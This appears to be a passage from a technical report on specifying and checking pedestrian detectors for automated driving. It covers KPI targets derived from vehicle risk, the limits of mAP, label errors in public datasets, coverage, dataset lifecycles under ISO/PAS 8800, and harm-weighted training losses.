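A KPI entry should state the conditions in which it applies. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors that discard uncertain detections to keep the share of false ones below a limit. They set the uncertainty cut-off in one condition and tested it in another. When they treated each frame as independent evidence, they found that cut-offs chosen for near objects let through too many false detections of far objects to meet some limits, as did cut-offs chosen in clear weather and tested in rain. Counting whole recordings instead is sounder, because neighbouring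 frames resemble each other, but it left too little data to tell whether the limits held. Some cut-offs met the limit in the new condition only by discarding most of the correct detections, so a limit on false detections needs to be paired with a limit on missed ones.

### From a vehicle target to a network target

The hardest part of Define is setting the number in the KPI entry. Developers first need a number for the whole vehicle, which depends on what they compare the vehicle with. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out several rationales that ISO 21448 allows. Developers can start from accident statistics for the market where the car will drive, from the limits already accepted for comparable systems, or from an analysis of what further risk reduction is feasible. The white paper sets a positive risk balance as the goal, meaning fewer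 crashes on average than the average human driver has.

Suppose that this choice leads to a limit of 1 unhandled pedestrian encounter per million hours of driving. An encounter here is a situation in which the car must react to a pedestrian, and it goes unhandled if no sensor channel reports the person in time. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. Let T be the permitted number of unhandled encounters per hour, E the number of encounters per hour, and q the share of the network's misses that a second sensor channel also misses. The network may then miss at most

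p = T / (E × q)

of its encounters. With 20 encounters an hour, the car may leave 5 in 100 million unhandled. If the second channel also misses in 1 of every 1,000 cases where the network misses, q is 0.001 and the network may miss 5 encounters in 100,000.

The network's target miss rate depends heavily on q, the fraction of the camera network's misses that the second channel also misses. q is easy to confuse with the second channel's overall miss rate, which can be much lower. A lidar that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall may still miss one in 10 of those that the camera network misses, because heavy rain or a parked van can hide the same person from both. If q is 0.1, the network may miss no more than 5 encounters in 10 million. That target is a hundred times stricter than if q were 0.001, even though the network and the vehicle's safety goal are the same. Whether tests can demonstrate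 such low rates is a separate problem.

The example is also generous, because it gives perception the whole allowance and leaves none for errors in the planner or the brakes. E also depends on location, so the target would be ten times stricter in a district with 200 encounters an hour.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes a derivation of this kind down to the single image, for an aircraft. A camera on a taxiing plane looks for no-entry signs, and the crew gets a warning if the system confirms one. The safety analysis allows a chance of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation that it fails to confirm a sign. The network examines 12 images, and ordinary software confirms the sign if at least 6 contain a detection, so the system fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance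 of failure is

C(12,7) × p^7 × (1 − p)^5 + … + C(12,12) × p^12,

where C(12,k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At 0.1 the formula gives about 5 in 100,000, which happens to be the first target in the pedestrian example. On this reasoning, a network that misses a person in every tenth image could be good enough.

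But successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, a network could miss all 12 images of every tenth sign. It would still miss only one image in ten, but it would fail 500 times as often as the analysis allows. Pai replies that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirement, and that tests must use real, correlated sequences. This approach is defensible only if the specification keeps the limit for the whole sequence alongside the limit for a single image.

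Pai also explains what a miss probability means for a network with fixed parameters. Such a network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness comes from which images the camera captures. Formally, the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the network gets wrong. The same network can therefore have a different miss rate in another city, which is one more reason to state the ODD alongside the miss rate.

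Kurzidem and colleagues also rely on repeated images. Their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about one in four, on a test set with many difficult cases. The limit is fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Since 0.2518 to the ninth power is about 4 in a million, they conclude that combining nine consecutive images would meet the limit if the images are independent. They then show why their images may not be independent, using the examples of a worker bending to tie a shoe and another hidden behind a box. A second weakness is that the calculation compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second fills 4,000 such groups in an hour. If a person were always in view, even independent misses would cause about 0.016 failures an hour, more than a thousand times the limit. The pedestrian example uses the encounter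 rate E to make this conversion to an hourly rate.

### Why average scores do not measure harm

A network that may miss 5 encounters in 100,000 has to catch 99.995 per cent of them. Published detectors look hopeless by comparison. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three on the public nuScenes recordings, and the best found 70 per cent of the cars. But the two percentages measure different things, because benchmarks count every labelled object in the scene and not only those the car must react to. The usual measures are these:

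- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the volume that the detected box and the labelled box share, divided by the volume they cover together. Benchmarks usually count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Precision** is the share of detections that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of labelled objects that the network detects.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R).
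- **Average precision (AP)** is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which developers trace by varying the confidence threshold for one class.
- **Mean average precision (mAP)** is the mean of AP over all classes.

None of these formulas accounts for speed, direction or injury. If a detected box is the right size for a four-metre car but is displaced by one metre along the car's length, the detected and true boxes share three metres out of five. The IoU is therefore 0.6 whether the detector has placed the car too near or too far away, but only placing it too far away leaves the planner with less room to stop than it has calculated. Similarly, as Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car in an adjacent lane lowers recall as much as missing a car on a collision course. In mAP, a good result on cars can offset a poor one on pedestrians, and the score covers a range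 of confidence thresholds although the car will drive with only one.

Researchers have tried to put the missing quantities in. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a conference paper from 2020 that they reposted in 2025, proposed a single score that takes account of each object's speed, orientation, distance, size and potential for damage. A successor came from the same group at the University of Tübingen: Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each missed object a weight,

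weight = criticality × severity,

with both factors between 0 and 1. Criticality depends mainly on how soon the paths of car and object meet. Severity comes from accident statistics and, for a pedestrian, depends on the car's speed and the person's age. The worst miss then counts 16 times and the next worst 4 times, so that many harmless detections cannot drown out one dangerous miss.

The safety score was tested on 159 simulated accident scenes. Mean precision was 0.996 and mean recall 0.950, while the mean safety score for objects was 0.697 and the lowest 0.019. The overall safety score, which averaged 0.552, also includes lane detection, so it is not comparable with these object-detection figures. In one scene, the detector misses a car coming from the left that is about to hit the test vehicle. As the car approaches, F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93, but the object score falls from 0.74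 to 0.04. The experiment shows that a detector can have a high F1 and still make a fatal miss. It does not measure how often this happens in traffic, because the sensors were statistical models designed to produce such errors and every scene contained a collision.

Kaul and colleagues, at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, express errors in physical units instead. For a missed object, they compute the braking that the car would need to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, this is

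a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At 50 km/h and with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object 30 metres ahead demands 3.7 m/s², just below their threshold for a critical error. At 15 metres it demands 8.9 m/s², close to what the tyres can deliver. For a phantom object, they add up the speed that the car would lose by braking for it.

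By these measures, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds. Detectors can also rank differently by these measures than by the number of errors. On nuScenes, one detector produced 40,172 phantom cars and another 36,239, but the first would have caused a third less needless braking because its phantoms didn't last as long. On a second dataset, the detector with more phantoms also caused more braking. The method doesn't account for where the lanes are, which is a serious limitation. About 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the test vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding errors worth examining, not for certification.

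Weighting by harm also requires agreement on which objects are critical, but no such agreement exists. Gamerdinger and colleagues (2026) compared criticality measures on simulated pedestrians, using labels they had to devise themselves because no standard ones exist. Time to collision, the most widely used measure, identified only 3 per cent of the pedestrians labelled critical. The best existing measure had an F1 of 0.39, and their new one reached 0.57 but still missed more than half. A safety-weighted score is therefore a poor sole criterion for release, because a wrong weight can hide a dangerous miss just as an average can. For the KPI specification, separate limits by class, distance and condition are cruder, but an assessor can see what each one leaves out.

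### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

These KPIs all count misses against labels, and the labels follow a definition of "pedestrian" that nobody can complete. A network could therefore meet its target for everyone the developers thought to call a pedestrian, and the car could still hit somebody they did not think of. More examples labelled under the same definition would not expose the gap.

Kurzidem and colleagues accept the premise and consider it impossible to derive definitive performance requirements for the network at the outset. They therefore start with an incomplete specification and refine it using the development cycle of ISO/PAS 8800. In the first round, they found three groups of people whom common detectors tend to miss: people hidden behind things they carry, people in unusual poses, and people in unexpected clothing such as a fire protection suit. They addressed the first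 with several cameras and the second with a conventional motion detector, which doesn't need a definition of a person.

This is a good answer to the demand for a complete definition at the start. It is a weaker argument for release, because a developer who stops finding new kinds of pedestrian may have found them all or may have failed to think of the rest. The motion detector is more convincing because it covers people no one has thought to define, as long as they move.

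Refinement also works only if the documents are updated as the network changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on automotive perception, mostly in Sweden. The interviewees described networks that change with each retraining while the written requirements stay the same, so the two no longer match. They also said that new abilities, such as predicting where a person will walk, bring expectations about accuracy and timing that nobody writes down or tests. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, and Saeeda and Abraham did not trace any accident to it. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would directly damage a safety case, because the evidence would support requirements written for an earlier version of the network.

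Refining one class can require changes to several definitions. Suppose developers who had treated scooter riders as pedestrians decide to make them a separate class. The labelling specification then needs a new boundary, and the dataset specification needs a new quota. The requirements must cover a wider strip beside the lane, because a rider at 20 km/h travels 18 metres while the car stops. The new class also needs its own encounter rate and value of q, so developers must return to the vehicle's target to derive its miss rate.

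## How are the training and test data specified and checked?

Nobody can write a full specification for a pedestrian detector, so the labelled data define much of what it should do. If the training data contain no scooter riders, detecting them is effectively left out of the specification, even if the requirements document lists them as a class. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that under ISO/PAS 8800 the focus of safety work likewise moves from the implementation to the data and tools.

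In Specify, the white paper's second step, developers turn the dataset and labelling specifications into recordings and labels.

### Three datasets

The white paper calls for three disjoint datasets. Developers fit the parameters to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions during training, and hold back the test set until training has finished. The sets should include negative examples, such as mailboxes, statues and posters of people for a pedestrian detector. These examples reveal false alarms and teach the network what to ignore. The test set should also contain boundary cases, such as a person pushing a scooter.

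Training and test sets can be dependent even if they share no files. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) reviews research on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings often come from the same streets. Networks that map the road from sensor data scored much lower when researchers split the data by location. A pedestrian detector may be less affected because people move, but it can still learn backgrounds that appear in both sets.

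Developers can avoid this overlap only if they know where each recording comes from. The white paper therefore recommends tagging recordings with the location, weather and sensor parameters. With location tags, developers can assign a whole district to one set.

Tags also help developers check the mix of pedestrian attributes, such as size, pose and clothing, and of attributes of the surroundings, such as lighting, weather and background colour. The white paper names coverage, relevance and equivalence classes as the minimum measures of whether the data are sufficient, but does not define them. Coverage is presumably the share of the listed attribute values that the data include, and relevance is whether the recordings belong to the ODD. Equivalence classes are groups of similar inputs, as in ordinary software testing.

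The data half of Specify produces six artifacts:

| Artifact | What it could contain for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Refined dataset specification | Quotas revised after the first recordings, such as more drives on unlit roads |
| Refined labelling specification | Decisions on cases that labellers disputed |
| Labelled dataset | Recordings, labels and the division into three sets |
| Labelling quality report | Measured rates of each kind of label error, by class and distance |
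| Dataset KPI report | Measured coverage, compared with the quotas |
| Scripting tools | Code that builds the sets and calculates the KPIs |

The scripts matter because a bug in the code that divides the recordings can put test data into the training set without showing up in the other five artifacts.

### Choosing classes and drawing boxes

Classes can be too fine or too coarse. According to the white paper, networks perform poorly when classes are hard to separate, such as "child" and "grown-up person". But if the only class is "dynamic object", the planner cannot predict how an object is likely to move. A sensible test for separating two classes is whether the planner would treat them differently. By that test, if the planner assumes a speed for each class, a Segway rider belongs with the cyclists, because a Segway moves more like a bicycle than like a person on foot.

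*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, 2025) studies labelling requirements for automated driving and reports that the main problems include ambiguity, difficult edge cases and changing requirements.

People can label each image by hand, correct boxes that a network has proposed, or let a tracking program follow an object from frame to frame. The last two methods are quicker, but a tracker can carry one bad box through a whole sequence, and a proposal can sway the person checking it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) found that labellers of Cityscapes, a set of street images, gave a class an average probability about 6 percentage points higher when it was suggested to them. The effect did not appear in KITTI, an older driving dataset.

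The white paper lists five typical errors in 3D labels: a wrong class, an overlooked object, a box in the wrong place, a box of the wrong size or orientation, and two boxes for one partly hidden object. Leaving a pedestrian unlabeled is particularly harmful. In training, the network learns to treat that person as background, and in testing, detecting them counts as an error.

### How many labels are wrong?

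Public driving datasets contain many errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes checked in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had several people relabel the pedestrians in KITTI and found that at least 18 per cent of the labels were missing or inaccurate (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 2025).

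The 2026 study extended this work to seven KITTI classes and to three other datasets. Labellers first marked every object with a point, then drew boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each box. The number of labelled objects rose by 5 per cent in Cityscapes and 60 per cent in KITTI. But KITTI's makers had deliberately left some regions unlabelled, and many of the new objects are tiny, so the size of the problem depends on what one counts:

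| Objects counted in KITTI | Missing labels | Relative to the 39,597 original labels |
|---|---|---|
| All visible objects | 22,710 | 57% |
| Only those outside the unlabelled regions | 6,650 | 17% |
| Of these, at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Of these, at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |

In KITTI's images, an adult is 40 pixels tall at roughly 30 metres and 25 pixels tall at roughly 50. The last two rows are therefore the relevant ones for a detector that must report pedestrians up to 40 metres away.

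Even the last row is a serious problem for a strict target. The invented KPI in Define allows 5 missed encounters in 100,000. If labellers overlook one encounter in a thousand, a test with 100,000 encounters has 100 that nobody can score, twenty times the permitted number of misses. The network may well miss many of the same people the labellers did, because small, dark or half-hidden figures are hard for both to detect, and those misses won't appear in the results.

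Label errors also distort published scores. Three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels had average precision between 65 and 79 on those labels and about 27 on the corrected ones. Much of this drop may come from the change in labelling rules, since the networks had learned not to report objects that KITTI leaves unlabelled. Three detectors that can search for any named object scored higher on the corrected KITTI labels, some only slightly. On Cityscapes, where the labels changed less, all six scored higher. The detectors ranked in largely the same order across the datasets, so old labels may be good enough for choosing between networks but not for measuring a miss rate.

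### What label errors do to a trained network

Researchers measure how label errors affect training by adding errors on purpose. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) shifted and rescaled each training box in KITTI with a probability of one half. The detection score was 0.502, compared with 0.629 for clean labels, a baseline quoted in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020). When the researchers also removed boxes and added false ones, the score fell to 0.317.

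*Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports how label noise affected networks that assign a class to every lidar point. Performance hardly changed with 2 to 5 per cent label noise, but at 10 per cent the mean IoU over all classes fell from 58 to 33 per cent.

Randomly added label errors partly cancel out over many examples, but real labellers tend to repeat the same mistakes, which a network can learn. A manufacturer should therefore not conclude that 5 per cent of wrong labels is acceptable.

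*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mistake in Argoverse 2 and in MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. Labellers had fitted boxes to the lidar points without allowing for this movement, so some boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the objects' calculated positions. Most of the error lay along the direction of travel and grew with speed. Nearby objects were as badly affected as distant ones.

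The researchers then moved the boxes in Argoverse 2's validation set by random amounts of a similar size. A detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its lead over the previous best detector. They did not retrain the detector, so the effect on training remains unknown. They also examined only ten sequences from each dataset, and for Argoverse 2 they chose the ten with the fastest traffic. Pedestrians are much less exposed to this error, since someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres during a scan, compared with 56 centimetres for a scooter rider at 20 km/h.

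### Finding the errors

One form of quality control is to split a difficult judgement into smaller questions. In the 2025 KITTI study, labellers answered "Is it a real human?" and "What is the activity?" instead of "Is it a pedestrian?" The average 95 per cent confidence interval for the answer narrowed from 0.41 to 0.29. But the two questions needed 22 answers per box instead of 11, and doubling the answers to the original question would probably have narrowed the interval about as much. A better reason to split the question is that it shows whether people disagree about the shape being human or about the person walking.

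Software can also search for labelling errors by comparing a detector's boxes with the labels. In the 2026 study, the simplest method, which ranks unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence, beat three specialised tools. At its best setting, it missed 38 per cent of the known errors in KITTI and 56 per cent in Cityscapes. These tools cannot find a person whom both the labeller and the detector missed. The labelling quality report therefore also needs a random sample of images that people search from scratch.

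Such a search found that the corrected labels still lacked 11.6 per cent of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8 per cent in Cityscapes, even though the project had paid for 5,000 hours of labelling across its four datasets. A manufacturer can focus on people near the car's path, but it should measure the remaining label error rate there and include it in the uncertainty of the detector's miss rate.

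Manufacturers often buy labels from other companies, which makes errors harder to trace. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) classifies the errors that arise along the supply chain, based on a study of six companies and four research institutes. Practitioners found the classification useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers.

### Why no dataset covers every combination

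Suppose developers describe a pedestrian by ten attributes: distance, position, pose, clothing, build, occlusion, direction of movement, lighting, weather and background. If each attribute has only four values, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Define's invented quota was 2,000 people for one combination of conditions. Applying it to every combination here would require more than two billion people.

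Even a shorter list of features can produce many combinations. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide published by BSI, describes a stop-sign detector whose developers want data for every viable combination of six features, of which there could be up to 1,728.

Combinatorial coverage sets a goal that developers can reach. Instead of every full combination, the data must include every combination of any t attribute values, where t is a small number. With k attributes of v values each, the number to cover is

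C(k,t) × v^t,

where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of k. For the ten pedestrian attributes, pairwise coverage (t = 2) means 45 × 16 = 720 pairs. One image contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 720. There are 7,680 combinations of three values and 53,760 of four. Coverage is the share of these that appear at least once, after developers have removed impossible ones such as low sun at midnight.

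Testers of ordinary software use pairwise coverage because many bugs appear whenever one or two settings take particular values. A pedestrian may instead become hard to detect only when several mild difficulties coincide. Take three attributes with two values each:

| Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Fully visible |
| Day | Rain | Partly hidden |
| Night | Dry | Partly hidden |
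| Night | Rain | Fully visible |

These four images cover every pair, but none shows a partly hidden pedestrian at night in the rain, even though Define's dataset specification has a quota for that case. Three-way coverage would include it, but might leave out the same pedestrian in dark clothing.

Coverage has two further limits. It includes only the attributes that someone listed, so electric scooters would not have appeared as a gap before anyone thought of them. It also treats a combination as covered after a single example, which is weak evidence because a network's output can change when a detail changes. Coverage is therefore best for finding gaps in a dataset, and quotas are still needed for the combinations that safety analysis identifies as dangerous.

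### Balanced data and the miss rate on the road

The white paper recommends that datasets be uniformly distributed, across both classes and the attributes within each class, and highly representative. One dataset cannot be both unless every condition is equally common on the road. Balance makes sense for training, because a network trained on few examples of pedestrians in the rain may learn little about them. However, the overall miss rate on balanced test data does not measure the miss rate on the road.

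Developers can recover the road rate if they know how common each condition is. Suppose they test 1,000 encounters in each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Misses in 1,000 encounters | Share of encounters on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1 | 70% |
| Day, rain | 4 | 10% |
| Night, dry | 10 | 17% |
| Night, rain | 45 | 3% |

The network missed 60 of 4,000 encounters, or 1.5 per cent. To estimate the road rate, developers multiply each condition's miss rate p by its share w of encounters on the road and add the results:

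p_road = w_1 × p_1 + … + w_4 × p_4
= 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.004 + 0.17 × 0.010 + 0.03 × 0.045
= 0.00415.

The balanced figure was more than three times the road rate, which is about 0.4 per cent. It would have been too low if the network had done worst in dry daylight. In a city where the four shares are 60, 10, 20 and 10 per cent, the same network would miss 0.75 per cent.

A representative test set of the same size would need no correction, but it would contain only 120 encounters at night in the rain and perhaps five misses, too few to learn much about the most dangerous condition. It is better to test plenty of rare cases, report each condition separately, and reweight the results to get the overall rate. Hawkins also advises against balancing the final test data the way developers balance training data. The stop-sign test set nevertheless contains extra images of extreme conditions,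 so its average would need reweighting too.

Reweighting assumes that the test encounters within each condition resemble those on the road, which is false if every night recording comes from a lit shopping street. Snow also needs its own row if the car will drive in it, because reweighting cannot correct for an untested condition.

Balanced training data can also distort confidence scores. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of pedestrians and lookalike objects, and its score of 0.8 is correct for that mixture. The odds of a pedestrian are then 4 to 1. If lookalikes are ten times as common as pedestrians on the road, the odds fall to 4 to 10 and the probability to 0.29. A planner that relied on the 0.8 would brake unnecessarily for many lookalikes, so developers should check calibration on data with realistic proportions.

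### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, with room to repeat stages when requirements change or problems appear on the road. By Abbaspour and colleagues' account, it has six main stages:

1. **Requirements:** developers derive what the data must contain from the AI safety requirements and the ODD.
2. **Design:** they plan the sources, metadata and division into sets.
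3. **Implementation:** they collect, prepare and label the data.
4. **Verification:** they check the dataset against its written requirements.
5. **Validation:** they check whether it suits its intended use.
6. **Maintenance:** they update it as conditions change, partly with recordings from cars already on the road.

A dataset with 2,000 pedestrians at night passes verification if the requirement was 2,000, but it should fail validation if all of them were under street lamps and the ODD includes unlit roads.

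Developers must also identify which data properties matter for safety. The specification lists nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It lists completeness and representativeness separately, which fits the distinction between having enough rare cases and having them in realistic proportions.

The lifecycle must include a safety analysis of the dataset. According to Hawkins, developers must look for insufficiencies in the data, find their root causes and determine whether these insufficiencies could violate an AI safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate each problem, and link them to the AI safety requirements. The work products are the lifecycle, the dataset requirements specification, and evidence from the lifecycle stages and safety analyses.

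One suitable method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. For "pedestrians at night", "less" might lead them to notice that few recordings come from unlit roads. The root cause could be that recording crews stayed in the city centre. The consequence would be missed pedestrians elsewhere, and the countermeasure would be a quota for recordings from unlit roads. Fault tree analysis works in the other direction, tracing a missed pedestrian back to possible gaps in the data.

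A data requirement can be easy to check and still do little for safety. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of requiring at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated would fail, so the requirement is a useful check on the labelling process, but they give no calculation connecting 10,000 images to a permitted miss rate. Another of their example requirements accepts pedestrian samples with up to 70 per cent of the body hidden and rejects one at 70.1 per cent. A child stepping out between parked cars is at first more hidden than that, so developers would need another requirement or safety measure to cover such cases.

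### Can synthetic data replace rare recordings?

For rare cases, the white paper allows developers to augment real images, for example by adding fog, or to synthesise new ones. It states that real data should remain "present and dominant", but sets no proportion. A proportion for the whole dataset would be a weak safeguard. If 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians are synthetic, the data are 99 per cent real, yet those 1,000 could include every pedestrian in fog. The rule makes more sense if developers apply it to each safety-relevant condition.

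Synthetic data are also less risky in training than in testing. If the network learns the wrong thing from artificial fog, a test on real fog can expose the problem. If the test fog is artificial too, the network may pass because it has learned the generator's quirks.

Recent guidance allows both uses. In the BSI guide, developers with too few images of heavy rain add generated ones and inspect a random sample for relevance and accuracy. Inspection catches obvious faults, but an image that looks real to a person can still differ from a real one in details that affect a network. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest simulating hazardous shadows, adding the scenes to the test set and treating the results as objective evidence of safety. Their own review of two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, gives reason for caution, because it found that both explicitly support only two of the nine data properties,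 traceability and verifiability, and partially or implicitly support completeness and representativeness.

Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 results are indirect evidence of the risk. Tools for finding label errors had done well on artificial errors in earlier studies, but did poorly on real ones in these experiments. The experiments tested labels rather than generated images, but the difficulty is similar because people who create artificial cases can miss problems they haven't thought of.

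Developers could test synthetic fog directly by training one detector with it and another without it, then comparing them on real fog images excluded from both training sets. The guidance from BSI and from Abbaspour and colleagues describes how to use synthetic data but doesn't include this comparison. In the stop-sign case, the chosen network maintains the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting of the image filter, so developers would still need recordings in real fog to find the visibility, in metres, at which the detector stops meeting this requirement.

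## What must be controlled and recorded while the network is trained?

Training begins once developers have the labelled data, the network's architecture and the KPIs. In Develop and Evaluate, the third step, they train the network, look for its failures, retrain it and shrink it to fit the car's computer. Many of their choices can change which pedestrians the network misses while barely changing its average score. In the white paper, the eleven companies therefore want developers to track these choices as well as the results.

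### Putting harm into the loss

For a detector that decides whether an image region shows a pedestrian, a common loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else, and p is the network's score for "pedestrian". A pedestrian with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss. A mailbox with a score of 0.9 adds the same amount, so this loss treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Developers can weight each error by its harm instead:

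L = −[m × y × log(p) + f × (1 − y) × log(1 − p)],

where m is the harm of missing this pedestrian and f the harm of a false alarm.

Suppose the training data contain three groups of 100 regions, and the network cannot tell the regions within a group apart. It has to give them all the same score. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when that score is the share of pedestrians in the group. With m = 10 and f = 1, every pedestrian counts as ten, and the best scores rise:

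| Group of 100 similar regions | Pedestrians | Score, equal weights | Score, misses weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear figure | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Dim upright shape | 20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Faint smudge | 2 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

If the car treats every score above 0.5 as a pedestrian, the first network flags only the clear figures. It misses 22 of the 112 pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms. The weighted network also flags the dim shapes, so it misses 2 pedestrians and raises 90 false alarms. False alarms are also a safety risk, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. In one nuScenes recording, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom object that stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds.

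In this example, the developers could have got the same decisions from the first network by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.09. The weight did not make the network better at telling pedestrians from posts. Like balanced training data, it also distorted the scores, so a dim shape that scores 0.71 is a pedestrian only one time in five.

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) measured this trade-off with a simple classifier that predicts the navigation failures of simulated robots. Weighting by harm raised the share of near-misses the classifier caught from 85.1 to 98.5 per cent, and its false-alarm rate from 14.3 to 33.3 per cent. A more elaborate weighting, which also considered speed, distance and sensor noise, caught 99.8 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 49.9 per cent. When Ferzana set both weighted versions to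 the same false-alarm rate, they caught 98.4 and 98.6 per cent. Nearly all of the elaborate weighting's additional gain had come from raising the alarm more often, so a claim that a new loss is safer needs a comparison at equal false-alarm rates.

Weights that differ between pedestrians can do more, because a single threshold cannot favour the person about to step in front of the car. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1, based on distance and the earliest possible collision. They put it into the focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that plays down easy examples:

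FL = −α × (1 − p)^(2 − κ) × log(p),

where α is a constant and κ = 0 gives the ordinary focal loss. One detector's recall for critical pedestrians rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent and another's from 91.8 to 95.0, while overall precision changed by less than a percentage point. But the validation data contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the gains amount to four or five people. The formula also has an odd property. At κ = 1 it multiplies the loss by five for a pedestrian with a score of 0.8, but only by 1.1 for one with a score of 0.1, whom the network is actually missing.

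Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, used a loss that gives more weight to the side of an object's box that faces the car, so a box placed too far away is penalised more than one placed too near. They added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the car's path, and averaged the results of ten training runs for each version. On recorded drives, the rate at which planned paths collided with other road users fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who chose by that score would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

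### Gradient descent and its settings

To lower the loss, the training program calculates the gradient g, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves the parameters θ a small step the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η × g,

where η is the learning rate. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the raw score behind p is simply p − y. Each pedestrian among the dim shapes contributes −0.8 when the score is 0.20, and each of the other objects contributes +0.2. Twenty times −0.8 and eighty times +0.2 cancel out, so the score stays there. A weight of 10 multiplies the pedestrians' contributions by ten, and the score climbs until the two sides balance again at 0.71.

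Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose and training does not adjust. The companies list the layer types, regularisation, solver (the exact update rule), learning rate and batch size. Rabe, Milz and Mäder, in *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, add the number of passes through the data and how developers set the initial parameters.

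These settings can affect rare cases before common ones. If one image in a thousand shows a wheelchair user, 98 per cent of batches of 16 images contain none, compared with 77 per cent of batches of 256. Regularisation stops a network from memorising its examples, which usually improves its performance on new images, but it may also keep the network from learning to recognise an unusual kind of pedestrian that appears only a few times.

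### The same recipe, a different network

Training also depends on chance. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two training runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks.

Average scores often don't show this. In *Order Matters* (2026), researchers trained four detectors with three seeds each on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The scores were around 50, with standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15. *LUMA* (2026) reports a similar spread of 0.11 points for networks that label street scenes. In *CLOVER* (2026), a composite driving score varied by less than 0.02 points across three seeds.

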